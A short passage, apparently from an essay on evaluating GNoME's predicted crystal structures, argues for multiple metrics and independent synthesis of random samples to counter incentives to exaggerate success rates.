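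On the institutional reading, the remedy is to change what people reward. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures at once, since they are harder to game together, and combining them with qualitative accounts. For a list of crystals, the measures could include the counts at several hull distances, the share that is probably disordered, the share with known relatives and the results of every attempted synthesis.

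Choosing the wrong remedy would leave the problem unsolved. Careful wording would leave the disordered structures in GNoME's list, where they could still mislead searches for useful properties. A better proxy would not remove the incentive to exaggerate, and might strengthen it by making the next list look more trustworthy. Independent synthesis of random samples helps with either problem because it gives readers an unbiased estimate of the success rate. If the samples come from more than one level of selection, they also begin to supply the missing curve of success rate against selection.
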